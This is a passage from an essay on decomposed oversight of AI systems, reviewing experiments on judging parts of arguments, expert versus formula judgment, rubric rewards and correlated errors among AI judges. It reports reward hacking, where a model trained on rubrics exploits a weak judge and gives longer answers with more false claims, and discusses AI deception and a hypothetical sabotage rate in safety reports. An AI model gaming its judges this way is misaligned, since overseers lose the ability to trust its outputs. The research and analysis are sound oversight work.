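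People did much better on the same 17 conversations, getting 13 right, when they read them whole and saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. The only possible answers were yes and no, so any help from the model must have come from the explanations or the order of the answers. The two conditions involved different people and only 17 conversations, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the splitting itself lowered accuracy.

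The rule for passing subtasks to people also failed. It assumed that the model's confidence would be lower on answers that were likely to be wrong, but on the deception datasets its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The same weakness appeared when Xu and colleagues used confidence to decide which whole questions to give to people. People were right and the model was wrong on 85 of the 952 test questions, but the method gave people only nine of these. Overall accuracy rose from 68.9% to 69.3%.

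Xu and colleagues suggest several remedies that they have not yet tested. The instructions could depend on the type of task, so that a subtask about a conversation would be to check whether the assistant's behaviour fits its stated goal. The instructions could also limit the model to five or six subtasks and require it to include the step that determines the answer. The first remedy should prevent the gardening error, because whoever writes the instructions already knows that deception is the issue. Requiring the decisive step is harder, because the model has to identify that step. For deception, they also propose showing people the complete conversation with suspicious passages highlighted. A person could then notice something the model had not marked, if the conversation was short enough to read in full.

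## Judging one part without seeing the rest

After a reviewer chooses the parts, someone has to judge each one without seeing the others. Ought tested this directly with film reviews and reported the results in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (January 2020). In the earlier experiment that Wentworth cited, Ought had asked programmers to solve problems in ten-minute turns. Neither experiment worked well, and people still disagree about how much that counts against decomposed oversight.

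### Arguments about film reviews

In each trial, an expert read a complete review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% confident that the claim was true or that it was false, and Ought treated this opinion as the right answer. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using subclaims and quotations from the review. Another expert who had read the review added quotations to rebut the argument.

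The judges never saw the full review. In the version Ought called depth 2, some judges saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with quotations for and against it, and estimated how likely that subclaim was. Each side could quote up to 200 characters in total from a review that might run to 5,000. At depth 1 the quotations supported the main claim directly, and at depth 0 the judges saw only the main claim.

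At least four people judged each step. Ought took the value at a chosen percentile of their estimates and passed the step if that value was above a threshold. An argument passed only if all its steps did. With a threshold of 50%, an argument whose steps scored 90%, 85%, 80% and 30% would fail because of the last step.

The analysis covered 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false, and used 2,722 judgments. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and accuracy is the share of all claims that the method classified correctly.

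| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only (depth 0) | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Claim and quotations (depth 1) | 9 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Claim, subclaims and quotations (depth 2) | 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.69 |

These figures are optimistic because Ought chose the percentile and the threshold after seeing the results, separately for each depth. The top row shows the effect of this fitting. Judges who saw only the claim gave a median estimate of 50%, and when they had to choose between true and false, they were right about 20 of 51 claims. With fitted settings, they still reach perfect precision, by accepting just two claims. Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time, so an accuracy of 0.69 is a modest gain. The results for depths 1 and 2 differ by only a claim or two, and some depth-2 judges had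 more text to read. Ought accepts that the results don't show whether the extra depth helped.

The depth-2 results also changed a great deal with the settings. Ought gives three examples:

| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Share of true claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

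The 1st percentile is close to the lowest estimate, so that setting lets the most sceptical judge veto a step. It did best because most judges were too trusting. Even when the experts had invented a false claim, the average estimate for a step was usually above 50%. Judges who noticed a flaw were often in the minority, so their doubts had little effect on the median. But a regulator couldn't simply adopt the veto, because the more people judge a step, the more likely one of them is to doubt it even if it is sound, and the number of judges per step varied in this experiment.

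Judges detected some bad steps in isolation. At the 25th percentile, nine arguments for false claims contained a step that scored below 25%, compared with one argument for a true claim.

### Why the judges went wrong

Ought examined the mistakes under the middle setting, which were nine false claims accepted and twelve true ones rejected. Some came from lost context. One false claim, that a film features a group of high-school activists, was supported by the quotations "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, which the full review makes fairly clear, for instance by mentioning that one of them has graduated from college. In the general pattern Ought describes, a claim looks more than 60% likely given only the quotation, but is less than 10% likely given the whole review. Sometimes a 300-character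 rebuttal would have corrected the impression, but in other cases the evidence was spread through the review and no short quotation could convey it.

Judges also rejected true claims because they lacked context. In one film review, a long paragraph follows a character called Ruth as she deals with a racist at the nursing home where she works, sits in traffic behind a truck belching smoke, and has the plot of her book spoiled by a stranger in a bar. Anyone who reads the paragraph can tell that the reviewer likes the film, though no single sentence in it is favourable. This is a mild example of holism, because a judge would have needed only the paragraph, not the whole review.

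The judges made other mistakes because a step was too complicated. An expert claimed that the reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The expert supported this with subclaims that the reviewer discusses the film's politics, its criticism of Chinese communism and its controversial reception, and is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban. These subclaims don't show that the political statement was what pleased the reviewer, who in fact cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges had enough information to notice this gap but missed it. The rebutting expert saw the problem but could respond only with quotations, and so had no way to tell the judges that evidence was missing.

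The experts made the remaining mistakes. Some claims were ambiguous or not clearly true. In other arguments, the quotations were weak, or a subclaim failed because it was more specific than necessary, and the true claim it supported then failed under the weakest-step rule.

Ought recorded the causes for each argument, often more than one. Grouped in this way, they come to:

| Cause | False claims accepted (of 9) | True claims rejected (of 12) |
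|---|---|---|
| Lost context | 3 | 6 |
| Complicated steps and gaps that judges overlooked | 9 | 0 |
| Poor claims, arguments or rebuttals | 4 | 10 |

Of the causes on Ought's list, only lost context directly supports holism. Splitting a complicated step further might make it easy, and a second expert could remove ambiguous claims. Lost context contributed to nine of the 21 mistakes, but eight of those nine also had another listed cause. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for holism, even though its overall results were poor.

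The experiment also had no comparison group of ordinary participants who read whole reviews and judged the same claims. If they too had misjudged the ambiguous claims, isolation would not explain those mistakes. The claims were also unusual, because Ought's staff wrote them under instructions to choose ones that suited a depth-2 argument.

### Programming in relay

Ought's earlier experiment limited people's time instead of what they could read. From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles solved by writing code. A typical easy one asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player had ten minutes to make notes in a shared document and write some code. The next player, who had seen none of this before, took over the notes and code for ten minutes, and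 so on until somebody found the answer.

The volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. Only 25 had more than five players. The players worked for 48 hours in total, or about 72 minutes per problem on average. One of these programmers working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes, so many of the relays would have ended too early even if taking turns had only doubled the time. Nobody solved the same problems alone for comparison, and Ought concluded only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient.

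Players often couldn't tell from the notes what to do next. One participant remembers opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but no clear next step, and sometimes needing a full ten-minute turn just to read the notes. Players began to label their notes and cross out dead ends so their successors would know what to skip. On one problem, several players spent their turns tidying the document instead of working on a solution.

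The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task. On a problem about prime numbers, for example, an earlier player had worked out that the program needed a fast test for whether a number is prime. A programmer can write such a test in ten minutes without knowing what it is for. The interface is simple, since the test takes a number and returns yes or no.

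Finding a bug was much harder. The longest relay had 41 players, who had to count numbers that contain every digit and in which neighbouring digits differ by one. Their program kept a record of which digits each number had used so far, but one line recorded the first digit as unused. The mistake was still there when the program reached the last player. A player had to understand both the problem and how the program represented it to recognise the mistake, and ten minutes wasn't long enough.

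This bug is more informative about oversight than the low success rate, because finding it was a matter of checking. Dozens of people missed it even though they had access to all the code, because they lacked the time to take it in. That lack of time results from splitting work into short turns, so the failure isn't evidence that the work has no separable parts.

### Whether small experiments can count against large trees

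Rohin Shah expected the relay to go badly before anyone had played it. He guessed that on one hard problem the format would slow people down by a factor of more than fifty, because explaining your progress to someone else is difficult. On an easier problem, he thought the fifth player might ignore the notes and find the answer, and a participant later described much the same thing to Wentworth. Shah was still more hopeful than Wentworth about decomposition.

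Part of his reason was scale. If each agent in iterated amplification can ask two subquestions, after 100 rounds of training the system imitates a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, or about 10³⁰. Shah expected the imitation to be fairly poor, but thought a tree that large could use strategies unavailable to any human team. Another defender accepted that a few people with limited time might never solve the hardest exercise in a textbook they hadn't read, but thought the full scheme could still succeed. Ought's participants were also mostly untrained, and the trees in the review experiment had about four steps each.

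Wentworth answered that organisations seem to get worse as they grow. He added that you can defend any failed idea by saying that everything might change at an enormous size, so there has to be some independent reason to expect it. He is right that a reason is needed, because without one, no experiment that people can run could count against the scheme.

Ought's *AMA*, a question-and-answer session from August 2022, gives a more practical reason for caution about the results. The staff had found choosing a suitable task about as hard as designing the method. When an experiment failed, they couldn't tell whether the method was at fault or a simpler task would have worked. They described their findings as brittle and dependent on assumptions about the task. By then Ought had turned to Elicit, a research assistant built on language models. There, a question such as whether a study was double-blind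 might lead to the subquestion of whether a particular paragraph mentions a placebo.

The larger experiments with people that Ought had promised never settled the question. Stuhlmüller, Ought's chief executive, had described its early experiments as small, with participants who already knew the research. He planned to run more and longer ones with paid contractors. The film-review experiment did use a wider group. Evans (2020) announced its results in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai later commented under the announcement that the results didn't seem very conclusive and asked what had happened to the follow-up.

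Even a tree of 10³⁰ agents is made up of individual judgments, which researchers can test without building the tree. Bowkis and colleagues point out that splitting a task is useful as long as people can judge each part correctly more easily than the whole. Whether they can do this for safety research is an open question. If trained judges did no better on the parts than on the whole, across many tasks and several ways of splitting them, judgments of the parts would be a poor basis for a tree of any size. A fair experiment would let judges ask for missing context, as they could in a large tree.

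Researchers could also increase the depth of the decomposition tree while keeping each judge's time and reading limit the same. Ought expected a depth-5 tree to settle a wider range of claims reliably than a depth-2 tree. For comparison, a separate group would read everything and judge the same claims. If the tree's accuracy stopped rising well below that group's, and neither practice nor clearer instructions helped, it would be hard to blame the gap on the tree's size. Researchers would also need to sort the errors by cause. A growing share of mistakes from lost context would be evidence for holism, but a defender of decomposition could still hope to fix those that came from ambiguous claims.

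### Judges with and without the surrounding material

Recent studies have made the comparison that was missing from Ought's experiment, but with AI judges instead of people. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had the same judges check the same text with and without the source it was supposed to follow. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI system looked up three passages and answered that they didn't contain enough information. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge could also see the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

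Kumar and colleagues used three judges, the most expensive of which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. Each judge's score was the average of the share of faulty statements it flagged and the share of sound ones it left alone, so guessing gives 0.5. The best judge without the source scored 0.587, while the worst judge with it scored 0.775, so a more capable judge did not make up for the missing material.

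However, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source still found 98% as many errors as with the full text. This is good news for decomposed oversight, because it suggests that a small, well-chosen context can be enough. But the selection favoured passages similar to the claim being checked. In the safety report, the footnote about excluded tasks might have little in common with the sentence about the sabotage rate, so this kind of selection could easily miss it. A bad selection can also cause false alarms, which rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer when the judges received a plausible but wrong document of the same length.

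Feedback from an uninformed judge can make a system's work worse. In another of the tests, a model wrote text to meet a list of constraints, then revised it in response to a judge that had not seen the task. The share of constraints it met fell from 84% to 70%, and each further round made things worse. Telling the model to revise without giving it any feedback raised the share to 87%. A judge that saw the user's request but not the constraints did nearly as much damage as the one that had not seen the task. Developers who trained a system on verdicts from judges that lacked the necessary context might teach it to make its work worse.

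In mathematics, language models can judge a step more accurately when they see less of the solution. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) had models look for errors in written solutions, one step at a time. The models were 6 to 16 percentage points more accurate when they saw only a step's premises, the earlier steps it depends on, than when they saw everything that came before. Irrelevant material seems to distract them.

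The method also finds a kind of mistake that no judge of a single step could find. Suppose an early step gives the wrong number of apples per crate, 14, and a later step multiplies it by five to get 70 apples in five crates. The later step is correct given its premise, so its judge should pass it. Mukherjee and colleagues call this an accumulation error. Their program finds these errors by following the links between steps and marking any sound step that depends on a faulty one.

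These results are compatible with those of Kumar and colleagues. The judges of mathematical steps had everything they needed and less to distract them, while the judges without a source lacked something essential. In both studies, though, a process with access to the whole text selected what the judges saw. In the mathematics study, a language model read all the preceding steps and picked out the premises. The best models found more than 95% of them on school-level problems, but GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, found only 69% on a harder set. A mathematical step usually depends on a few earlier ones, which the solution normally includes, but nothing guarantees this for a claim about a film or about whether an AI system is safe.

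It is sometimes better to withhold relevant material from a judge. *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (2025) proposes that a judge should see the question and the steps leading up to the one being judged, but nothing after it, because knowing how the argument ends might influence the verdict. For example, a judge who has already read that the system is safe may be too easy on the part of the argument meant to prove it.

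Showing a judge everything doesn't guarantee a careful check either. *When Verification Fails* (2026) tested AI models on claims with several conditions. The evidence supported the most prominent condition but contradicted another, and the contradiction showed only when the model combined several parts of the evidence. Models of different families and sizes tended to accept such claims. If a developer claimed that its system attempted sabotage in three of 30,000 tasks and that the tasks were typical of ordinary use, a judge with the whole report might confirm the count from a table and never look for a footnote that undermines the claim that the tasks were typical.

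A reviewer could split the claim into its two conditions and still give both judges the whole report. One judge would then have to consider whether the tasks were typical, and could still see the footnote. This won't always help, because splitting a claim can introduce errors. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, finds mixed evidence on whether splitting claims makes them easier to verify. The method also requires judges who can read the whole report. An AI model may be able to do this in seconds, but the regulator's one reviewer cannot do it for every claim.

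## Parts that still require expert judgment

Some of the smallest questions in a decomposition stay hard even for a judge who can see everything relevant. Suppose the regulator has to decide whether the developer's test tasks resemble ordinary use. Someone who has tested many AI systems might find the tasks artificial without being able to give a rule that separates artificial tasks from real ones. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. For example, we can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to explain how.

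Even when experts can't explain how they reach a verdict, it may be possible to replace the verdict with scores for separate parts. The Dreyfus brothers' model of skill, in which experts no longer rely on explicit rules, suggests otherwise. But a doctor can use tacit knowledge to score one feature of a tissue sample, and a formula can then combine that score with others. Psychologists have been testing since at least the 1940s whether such formulas do better or worse than the expert's overall verdict.

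### Formulas and overall impressions

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared two ways of predicting things about people, such as how well a student will do. The two methods were holistic judgment, in which an expert forms an overall impression from all the information, and mechanical combination, in which a fixed formula turns the information into a prediction. The formulas generally did better. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, could find no study in which experts had beaten a formula that used the same coded information.

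One study Dawes describes closely resembles decomposed oversight. Doctors examined tissue from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. They scored several features of each sample and rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined their scores for the separate features did. The doctors had noticed the right features but combined them badly. Dawes thought this was typical, because people are much better at choosing and coding information than at putting it together.

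The formulas he studied were linear models, which multiply each factor by a weight and add up the results. In a proper linear model, a statistician chooses the weights that best fit known outcomes. In an improper one, the weights come from somewhere else, and may simply be equal. Dawes gives the example of two applicants for graduate study. One has 750 on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an admissions test, and a grade average of 3.3. The other has 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers would make the grades almost irrelevant, so each score has to be converted into its distance from the average, measured in standard deviations. Suppose that applicants average 650 on the test, with a standard deviation of 50, and 3.5 in grades, with a standard deviation of 0.2:

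$$\frac{750-650}{50}+\frac{3.3-3.5}{0.2}=2.0-1.0=1.0$$

$$\frac{680-650}{50}+\frac{3.7-3.5}{0.2}=0.6+1.0=1.6$$

With equal weights, the second applicant ranks higher. Doubling the weight of the test would reverse the order, but over many applicants such changes matter less than you might expect. If two factors are unrelated, a score that counts the first one double still has a correlation of 0.80 with a score that counts the second one double. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.)

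Dawes tried equal weights on students at the University of Oregon, using the test, the grades and the selectivity of each student's previous college. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings teachers later gave the students. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of only 0.19, though Dawes could compare them for just 23 of the 111 students. Even random weights gave an average correlation of 0.39, as long as each factor counted in the right direction.

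Another of his examples bears directly on holism. Experimenters gave each ellipse in a set a value based on its size, shape and greyness. They multiplied these features in pairs and added the products, so the contribution of size depended on the other two features. After practice, people's estimates had an average correlation of 0.84 with the true values. Adding the three features with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.97. The sum worked even though the features interacted, because an increase in any of them raised the value.

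In a safety review, detailed explanations of an AI system's decisions make the system easier to oversee if they are true. If they are false, more detail may lead the reviewer to trust the system more when they should trust it less. A formula that always gives points for detail would then raise the score when it should lower it.

### How large the difference is

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of workers and students. It included a study only if a formula and experts had predicted the same outcome from the same kinds of information. The experts had all the information the formula used, and in many cases more. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and outcome.

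| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion and potential for it | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results, such as finishing a degree | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Formulas fitted to one group of people tend to do worse on another group. Under the strictest correction for this, the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, but the experts did not do better than the formulas on either. In one small study of 38 students, the teachers' ratings did better than the formula (0.74 versus 0.54).

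Experts predict less accurately than formulas partly because they give the same factor more weight in one case than in another. A formula that consistently applies an expert's usual weights usually does better than the expert, which suggests that these variations don't generally reflect tacit insight. Dawes reports that for 26 of 29 psychologists who tried to distinguish neurosis from psychosis, a linear model of their own judgments was more accurate than they were. Kuncel and colleagues review earlier research that found experts add little or nothing beyond what a linear formula captures.

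Meehl recognized that experts should sometimes override a formula. A formula might predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction, because the formula doesn't account for the injury. The studies suggest that experts find such exceptions too often, and that they are wrong more often than right when they override a formula. However, an average over hundreds of job applicants reveals little about rare cases, which may be what a safety reviewer cares about most.

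### Splitting a numerical estimate

People can also split an estimate into parts and multiply them. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 students questions such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. Half the students answered directly. The others answered smaller questions, such as what percentage of people smoked cigarettes and how many cigarettes weigh a pound, and the researchers calculated the total from their answers.

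The split version was less accurate in one of 13 comparisons, and only slightly. On the tobacco question, 64% of the direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the split ones. Splitting made little difference when people already had a good idea of the answer, as with the number of families in the country.

Later experiments showed that splitting a question into parts can make estimates less accurate. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) collected 1,078 estimates from 280 people. Splitting improved accuracy on five of six questions whose answers were in the millions or more. For the number of car accidents a year, the typical error fell from a factor of 93 to a factor of 1.9. But splitting made estimates worse on three of four questions with small answers. For the number of Argentines who moved to the United States each year, people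 who answered directly were typically wrong by a factor of about 5, and people who answered in parts were wrong by a factor of about 47.

In the Argentine question, people were as uncertain about each part as about the answer, and their errors tended to go in the same direction. If two parts are each 20% too high, multiplying them gives an answer that is 44% too high. MacGregor's later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, therefore recommends splitting a question only when people can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues set a similar condition for splitting up safety research, where they expect some subtasks to remain matters of disputed judgment.

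The researchers in these experiments wrote the smaller questions themselves. In a side test by Armstrong and colleagues, 11 people who had to make their own split did worse than 11 who were given one, though the difference could easily be chance. Groups seem able to make useful splits. Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano Charreau and colleagues (2026), in *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, put 240 people into small online groups. Groups told to break a problem into parts made more accurate estimates than groups told to combine their initial guesses. In a further study of 160 people, splitting helped more when people did it together than when they did it alone. These groups could discuss every part in one conversation, unlike the isolated judges in factored cognition.

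### When to trust the expert instead

This research is the strongest evidence against the holist, because it includes judgments that experts thought were impossible to systematise. But people chose the factors in every study. Dawes himself wrote that a linear model cannot replace the expert in deciding "what to look for". The research therefore supports scoring the parts separately once someone has found them, but it does not solve the relevance problem.

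The outcomes were also measurable, so researchers could wait for the grades or the deaths and see which method had predicted them. It may be years before anyone finds out whether a safety report was right. Dawes thought equal weights were still reasonable when no one could measure the outcome, as long as people knew which direction each factor should count in. He may be right, but without a measurable outcome nobody can check whether the formula works.

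Correlations are also more useful for ranking options than for deciding whether one is acceptable. Dawes defended his use of them by arguing that most such decisions involve picking the best from a group, as an admissions committee does. Training an AI system is similar, because it favours the better of several answers. But a formula that ranks systems well is much less help to a regulator deciding whether one system is safe enough, because even the best may be dangerous.

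The obvious alternative is to trust the expert's intuition. In 2009, Daniel Kahneman, who had studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who had studied skilled decisions by firefighters and others, agreed on two conditions for when this is justified. The environment must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. Chess meets both conditions, while long-range political forecasting does not. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor sign of whether the conditions hold.

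Safety reviewers who never learn which of their approvals were mistakes lack the feedback they need to improve their judgment. Regulators could supply some by planting flaws in practice reports and telling reviewers afterwards what they had missed. Regulators could also use the reports to test whether scoring the parts separately detects the flaws better than reviewers' overall verdicts do. These tests would only measure how well people detect the kinds of flaw that someone thought to plant.

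Training an AI system against a score is a search for whatever the score rewards. The students and workers in these studies did not come from a similar search against the formula, which is another important difference between the studies and oversight.

### Rubrics as a target for training

Rubrics now provide this harder test of mechanical combination. A well-known example is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations for testing language models. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries helped develop it, and physicians wrote the criteria. The survey also notes that good average scores on HealthBench could hide dangerous weaknesses, since the models of the time did about a third worse in their worst cases.

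Developers can also train on such criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that rewarding a model for matching a known correct answer is the same as using a rubric with one criterion. With a longer rubric, physicians use their expertise once, to write the criteria, and an AI judge can then apply them to any number of answers.

A weighted sum of the criteria can reward the wrong answer even if the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose someone on blood thinners has hit their head and asks what to do. The rubric gives 5 points for telling them to go to an emergency department at once and 1 point for each of ten useful facts. An answer with all ten facts and no urgent advice scores 10/15, or 0.67. An answer with the urgent advice and four facts scores 9/15, or 0.60. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a model in training can learn to make up for missing a critical criterion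 by satisfying easier ones. Designers can reduce this problem by requiring several criteria to be met together before any of them counts.

A model can also learn to exploit the mistakes of the judge used to train it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes how researchers at Scale AI trained a small language model on medical and scientific questions, then had a panel of three much stronger models check the training judge's verdicts. With a weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65% later. With a stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

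The judge wrongly credited criteria in three ways, each about equally often: it accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, credited something the answer had not stated, or accepted a statement that was merely on the right topic. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a similar mistake called "vacuous credit", in which a judge gives a high score to empty assurances or general safety advice even though the required content is missing.

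### Answers that meet the criteria and are still bad

A better judge doesn't help if the rubric leaves something out. The answer about the head injury could give the urgent advice and all ten facts, then recommend aspirin for the pain, which would increase the risk of bleeding, and still score 1.0. A rubric that lists what a good answer contains doesn't cover that recommendation unless its author foresaw it.

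The Scale AI researchers found this problem on a large scale. They had the panel compare the medical model's answers from before and after training with the stronger judge. The panel's three AI systems preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the earlier version on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

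The researchers suggest that the model learned to include more because the rubrics rewarded inclusion. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and less than 9% was on avoiding faults or on claims the judge had to verify. The answers became longer and contained more false claims. This evidence is correlational, and the researchers ran each version of the training only once. But the disagreement also appeared on HealthBench, whose criteria came from physicians, so it isn't confined to rubrics written by a program.

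The judges without a rubric were AI models, so the experiment does not compare rubric scores with the overall judgments of human experts. The overall verdict has independent support here, because a count of the claims in the answers also found more false ones, although Meehl's findings might lead one to suspect the verdict rather than the score. Meehl's formulas predicted outcomes that did not adapt to them, whereas training changed the answers until the rubric was no longer a good guide to their quality.

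Researchers have proposed several ways to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each training step. MetaRubric revises the criteria in response to the model's errors, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects before training begins. Leaving out criteria at random doesn't add any that the rubric lacked, and revising them can do so only after a person or an automated system has identified the answers as bad.

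Quality may still have parts, since the judges without the rubric also scored correctness, relevance and conciseness separately, and these scores revealed the problem. A designer could add "contains no false or dangerous claims" to every rubric, which would cover the aspirin advice even if nobody had foreseen it. But judging that criterion takes medical knowledge and a reading of the whole answer. A judge could split the criterion further by checking each claim separately, but whoever checks the aspirin advice must also see the question, because the advice is dangerous only for someone who has hit their head or takes blood thinners.

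## How errors combine when the parts are put back together

Some verdicts will be wrong even if a reviewer chooses good parts and gives every judge the right context. The damage from a wrong verdict depends on the rule for combining the parts and on whether the judges tend to make the same mistakes.

### When every step has to be right

If a piece of work has n steps that must all be right, and each fails with probability p independently of the others, the whole succeeds with probability

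$$(1-p)^n$$

If a task has 100 steps that each fail independently 1% of the time, the chance that every step succeeds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For the whole task to succeed nine times out of ten, each step could fail only about once in 1,000 attempts.

The formula fits work in which each step builds on the last, such as a long calculation. When a reviewer accepts a safety report only if all 100 leaves pass, the formula applies to false alarms but not to missed flaws. If judges wrongly reject 1% of sound leaves, the reviewer will turn down 63% of sound reports. But a report with one flawed leaf gets through only if the judge of that leaf misses the flaw, and the other 99 leaves don't make that more likely.

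The reviewer could reduce the false alarms by sending each rejected leaf to a second judge and rejecting it only if both object. If the judges' mistakes are independent, the share of sound reports rejected falls from 63% to 1%. But the second judge can also clear a real flaw that the first one caught, so if each judge misses 10% of flaws, the pair will miss 19%.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, measured how errors build up in GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. The model had to evaluate expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6, either by answering at once or by writing out each intermediate expression, starting from the innermost brackets.

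| Levels of nesting | Correct, step by step | Correct, answering directly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 15% |
| 2 | 39% | 4% |
| 3 | 17% | 2% |

Writing out the steps helped at every level, but a single wrong step often made the final answer wrong. If each level had succeeded 66% of the time, accuracy at three levels would have been 29%. The actual accuracy was 17%, and EleutherAI concluded that the individual steps had also become harder.

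Accuracy fell faster, from 22% to 6% to 1%, when each function in a series called the previous one several times, because the number of subtasks then grew exponentially. On word problems, GPT-3 scored 21% or 22% with or without the steps, close to the 20% expected from guessing. EleutherAI suspected that a single step still contained the hard part, working out which calculation to do. GPT-3 is long obsolete, and a later system completed more than a million steps without a mistake by taking a vote on each one.

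### Judges who make the same mistakes

Voting works very well when mistakes are independent. If each of three judges is right with probability q, the majority is right with probability

$$3q^2-2q^3$$

If each judge is right 99% of the time, the vote is right 99.97% of the time. With a vote like this at every step, the chain of 100 steps would succeed 97% of the time instead of 37%.

But if the judges always make the same mistakes, three are no better than one. Showing them only part of the work can be enough to cause this. Thirty judges who see only page 112 of the safety report will all approve its arithmetic, because none of them has read the footnote on page 231.

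AI judges share mistakes even when they have all the material. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) collected stock-market predictions from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single model. It would have been right 64.9% of the time if the models' mistakes had been independent.

Researchers often express this loss as an effective number of judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

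In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correlation between any two models' mistakes averaged 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. An unlimited number of models with the same average correlation would be worth only 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. Some of their shared mistakes may be defensible, since Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed.

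More accurate judges can still tend to make mistakes on the same questions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made mistakes together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time.

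The evidence is mixed on whether using models from different companies avoids this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between leading models from different companies as between three of Google's. Adding five weaker models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of all eleven was right only 91.5% of the time, less often than the three strongest models, because the weaker ones made more mistakes.

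Voting can even discard a correct answer that one of the judges has found. On questions about Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer.

A reviewer can't measure these correlations directly without known answers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) shows how much this uncertainty matters. If one judge accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, both will accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but up to 5% if their mistakes overlap.

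Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The reviewer asks both judges about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both judges accept both claims, they share at least one mistake. The check misses shared mistakes when both judges consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. It therefore gives only a minimum number of shared mistakes, so a low count is not evidence that the judges share few.

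### Sound verdicts that do not add up

Majority votes can produce contradictory results even when every voter is consistent. For example, three reviewers might agree to trust a report's sabotage figure only if both the test tasks resembled ordinary use and the developer ran the tests as described.

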